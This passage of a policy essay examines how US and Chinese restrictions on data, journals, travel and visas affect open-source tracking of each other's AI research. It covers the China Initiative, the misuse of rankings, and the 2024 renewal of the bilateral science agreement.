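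By May 2026, some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the rule now covered the spouses and children of certain executives. Both reports cite unnamed people, and the ministry responsible did not comment. The exit bans that took effect on 15 September are better documented. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that they apply to, among others, people whom the authorities consider a danger to "industrial or technological security".

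These travel limits make it harder to hold the informal expert talks that monitoring is supposed to support. They also make it harder to interpret a famous researcher's disappearance from foreign conferences, since he may have joined a secret programme or just failed to get permission to travel. Officials reportedly choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country rather than by their rank or employer, so his absence may show that Beijing values his work without showing what the work is.

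### What the United States closed

On 4 April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund American medical research, barred institutions in China and five other countries from their controlled-access databases. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gives protecting participants' data as the reason. The ban covers 21 databases on subjects such as genetic variation and cancer, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred from NIH databases* (2025). NIH also ended projects that were already using the data, a spokesperson told Fierce Biotech (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*).

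China also complained about closed sources. In *Data Blockades Obstruct Global Scientific Progress*, published in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Li (2025) called the ban on access to NIH databases "data protectionism" and said that Washington was using national security as an excuse. Li is right that medical research depends on shared data, but the two countries' closures affected AI monitoring differently. The NIH databases hold information about patients and volunteers, which researchers always needed permission to use, while CNKI holds work that its authors had already published. Chinese analysts can still read American AI papers, many of which are free online.

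American limits on students and scientists may matter more. In 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and NIH told American scientists not to share their grants with foreign partners, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. About 124,350 Chinese graduate students were in the United States in 2023, while only 469 Americans were studying in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024).

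Fewer visas would therefore reduce what China learns about American laboratories much more than the database ban did. The United States would also learn less about China, because visiting students know which Chinese research groups do good work and which only claim to. CSIS similarly argues that working with Chinese scientists helps Americans understand China's scientific establishment.

### Does secrecy lead to more secrecy?

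CSET argued in 2023 that hiding research can start a vicious cycle. When one country restricts access to its journals, its rival can no longer judge its progress, makes a false assumption and takes measures against a threat that may not exist. The first country responds with measures of its own. Meanwhile, the rival tries to steal research it used to be able to read, and takes more than it would have found in the journals. The first country then hides its research more carefully.

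The events of 2023 only partly fit this argument. If the Wall Street Journal was right, the cycle began when Americans used public Chinese sources to write reports that alarmed Beijing, and they then lost access to some of those sources. CSET's advice to keep research visible doesn't address this problem, because a country that follows it has to accept what foreigners do with the information.

There is also no good public evidence on whether the closures led to more spying. American intelligence agencies preferred secret sources even when Chinese databases were open, and Chinese agencies would have reasons to spy on American laboratories no matter how much those laboratories published. Closing a journal probably increases demand for secret collection, but nobody outside the agencies can say by how much.

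The claim about false assumptions has better support. Brussee and von Carnap expect foreigners to see China's grand plans but not how messily officials carry them out. People will find it easier to believe that China is about to collapse or about to take over the world when there are fewer documents to correct them. Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed foreigners for a similar reason.

CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argued that the restrictions made both countries less safe. CNAS would object in any case because its own research depends on such data, but the concern is reasonable. If Beijing closes a database, it may prevent one embarrassing report but face several worse ones based on guesses.

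### Does openness help a rival?

The main argument for closure is that published research helps competitors develop technology. CSET says that China's state monitoring system transfers foreign technology as well as tracking it. American counterintelligence officials warned in ODNI's *Safeguarding Academia* (August 2025) that foreign actors exploit academic openness through means such as covert recruitment and illicit data transfers. Joint research also carries risks. According to the Congressional Research Service, American patent officials in 2017 identified more than 400 Chinese patents linked to projects under the two countries' science agreement, which brought the United States no commercial benefit.

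These harms are real, but most come from recruitment, theft or joint projects rather than from public papers. A government that stopped its scientists from publishing would still face all three, and it would slow down its own laboratories, whose researchers read the same papers.

The argument is strongest for detailed methods, code and model weights, which an engineer can use directly. It is much weaker for the information analysts need most, such as who received a grant, how large it was and where the work is taking place, because nobody can build a model from those details. A government worried only about technology could withhold a sensitive method and still publish the title, authors and funding. China's science ministry instead removed the values of its key grants, which suggests it had some other concern.

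Governments may worry that public records give a rival targets. Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, cite a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials complained that think tanks had mined open data to justify hard-line policies such as limits on technology sales. The complaint is understandable, because few of the military suppliers that CSET identified were on American sanctions or export-control lists. An American official could see that as a reason to add many of the others, and a supplier might reasonably wish that the tender had never been public.

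The case for openness has to acknowledge that it can do harm. A country that publishes its tenders gives rivals a way to hurt its companies. But open tenders and company registers also help its own government catch corruption and help honest businesses find customers. Brussee and von Carnap expect Beijing to keep much of this information public for such reasons.

### How does a ranking become a policy?

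The organisations that pay for trackers usually care about the results. Open Philanthropy, an American funder concerned about the risks of advanced AI, provided $55 million to start CSET in 2019. Government bodies such as CAISI and ISTIC, and companies such as Digital Science, also have their own interests. These interests affect which questions they study, though they don't make their figures wrong. For example, a funder worried about China's army will probably pay for more studies of Chinese military contracts than of Chinese safety research.

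The larger distortion often happens after publication. For example, a careful study might find that China publishes three times as many AI papers as the United States, and a newspaper might shorten this to "China leads in AI". A science agency could then use the headline to ask for a bigger budget. An official who wants tighter export controls could cite it as proof that China is dangerously strong, and an opponent could cite it as proof that the controls have failed. The study counted papers and did not measure AI capability or the effect of export controls, which these arguments depend on.

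The science agency and the official could have used the opposite result just as well. If China were behind, the agency could ask for money to protect the lead, and the official could say that export controls were working. A good test of whether people are relying on the ranking is to ask what result would change their minds. Someone who would want the same policy whichever country came first isn't relying on it, and should have to defend the policy on other grounds.

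Policymakers could also choose their measures a year in advance, before they see the results, which would make it harder to switch to whichever table suited them. A debate about research funding might use highly cited papers, with credit divided between countries. A debate about chip exports should use estimates of computing power and tests of released models.

### What can happen to the scientists?

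Country rankings are built from databases that list thousands of people. The China Initiative shows the risk to them when a government starts to treat ordinary scientific links as signs of wrongdoing. The US Justice Department launched the programme in 2018 to pursue economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned scientists who had not disclosed ties to China. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding such ties from an agency that funded his research. They dropped the charges a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias.

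Prosecutors, not think tanks, brought these cases, so the cases show that an affiliation can harm a scientist, but not that trackers cause that harm. The danger is that a tracker makes affiliations much easier to find. CSET notes that most Chinese scientists working on advanced AI have worked abroad or will, and that many hold positions in two countries. A foreign affiliation is so normal in this field that it is very weak evidence of anything improper.

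An affiliation in China is weak evidence that a scientist is passing on secrets, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10,000 scientists of Chinese origin work in the United States and ten of them pass on secrets. Suppose also that 4,000 of the scientists, including all ten, have an affiliation in China. An investigator who flagged everyone with an affiliation would find all ten, but the other 3,990 suspects would be innocent.

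Wrong matches would add to the harm, and the mistaken suspicion would fall mostly on people of Chinese origin. Chinese surnames come from a pool of only about 200 characters, according to CSET, so a database is more likely to confuse two Chinese scientists than two people with rarer names.

The damage appears to extend beyond the people under investigation. CSIS reports that joint American and Chinese publications have fallen since 2018, while China's work with the European Union has kept growing. American scientists did not replace the lost partners, and several studies found that investigations had reduced American scientific output overall. The pandemic also cut contacts sharply, so the China Initiative can't explain the whole decline. Still, the growth of China's work with Europe suggests that American policy had some effect.

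Monitors can easily reduce the risk. Most findings about a country need only totals for institutions, so a report can leave out the names of junior scientists. When a name matters, the analyst can ask the person to check the entry before publication. An investigator could still collect the same public records, but would have to do the matching themselves.

### Is public evidence easier to challenge?

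The best defence of open-source monitoring is that the people it describes can dispute its claims. If a tracker wrongly lists a scientist as working at a military university, she can point to her actual employer, but she may never learn that the same mistake in an intelligence agency's secret file lost her a visa.

Letting outsiders check the evidence is a defence only if they can see enough of it. CSET offered its 850 papers for inspection, but it was much easier for a critic to show that one of them was irrelevant than to show that the experts had left out a better one. A correction may also come too late for a scientist who has already lost a grant or a job.

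Closing the sources makes claims based on them harder to check. Several American government reports had cited the Qichacha database. When it began to require a Chinese phone number, much of their evidence became hard to verify, according to The China Project. For a while, a reader in Shanghai could check a claim by the US government more easily than a reader in Washington could. Analysts should save a dated copy of every important page when they first use it. A copy isn't as good as the live source, because readers have to trust that nobody altered it, but a second copy at an independent library would help.

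### Which remedies has anyone tried?

The US-China Science and Technology Agreement, first signed in 1979, is the closest thing to a real test. It gave Americans Chinese data on earthquakes, weather and influenza, but lapsed in August 2024 amid complaints that China did not share data fairly, according to The Jakarta Post's *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China* (2024). On 13 December 2024, officials signed a five-year extension.

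The new text addresses some of these problems. Each government must use its "best efforts" to give the other side's scientists access to relevant institutions, data and materials, and neither should arbitrarily detain them or stop them from leaving. A new annex on transparency and reciprocity provides a way to exchange government data. But CSIS points out that agencies can choose whether to use it, and that the agreement now covers only work between governments. The agreement therefore doesn't help a university that loses access to CNKI.

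The renewed US-China science and technology agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI, according to Lan (2024), *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, in the state-run magazine Beijing Review. ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* also reported that the agreement covers only basic research. So the two governments agreed to share data more fairly in the fields where they trust each other most.

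Domestic law can also limit what governments share. The US-China agreement makes cooperation subject to each country's "laws and regulations", but the Chinese text uses a word for lower-ranking rules, according to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025). China IPR worries that this could let minor rules override the terms on ownership of technology, and the same wording might create a similar problem for the terms on data. Domestic rules took priority in the United States when NIH closed its databases less than four months after the signing. Later that month, the press reported that the State Department planned to close the office responsible for such agreements.

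The United States would have little to offer in a separate deal on access to journals, because China can already read most American AI papers. It could threaten to close them, but closing them would hurt American scientists and be almost impossible to enforce. China restored access to most of CNKI without any public deal, which suggests that quiet requests from libraries and businesses may achieve more than a demand for strict reciprocity. Qichacha launched its overseas platform while Beijing was trying to win back foreign businesses.

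The two countries could start with a joint register of AI researchers who agree to take part, listing their names in Chinese characters and their current employers. It would contain no technology and would prevent many wrong matches. Scientists might refuse to join if they thought investigators would use it, so it would have to include only what they already publish about themselves. Governments could also tell each other beforehand why they are closing a database. A rival would then be less likely to mistake a privacy review for the start of a secret programme, although it would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

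Third-country monitoring already exists, but it solves only part of the problem. Brussee and von Carnap tested Chinese government websites from nine places and found them harder to reach from the United States, the Netherlands and Thailand than from some places closer to China. An institute in Singapore might therefore have slightly better access than one in Washington, and both governments might find its results easier to accept. But being outside the rivalry does not guarantee trust, since China sanctioned MERICS, a German institute. An institute that wanted both sides to trust it would have to study American laboratories as closely as Chinese ones and publish its findings in both English and Chinese.
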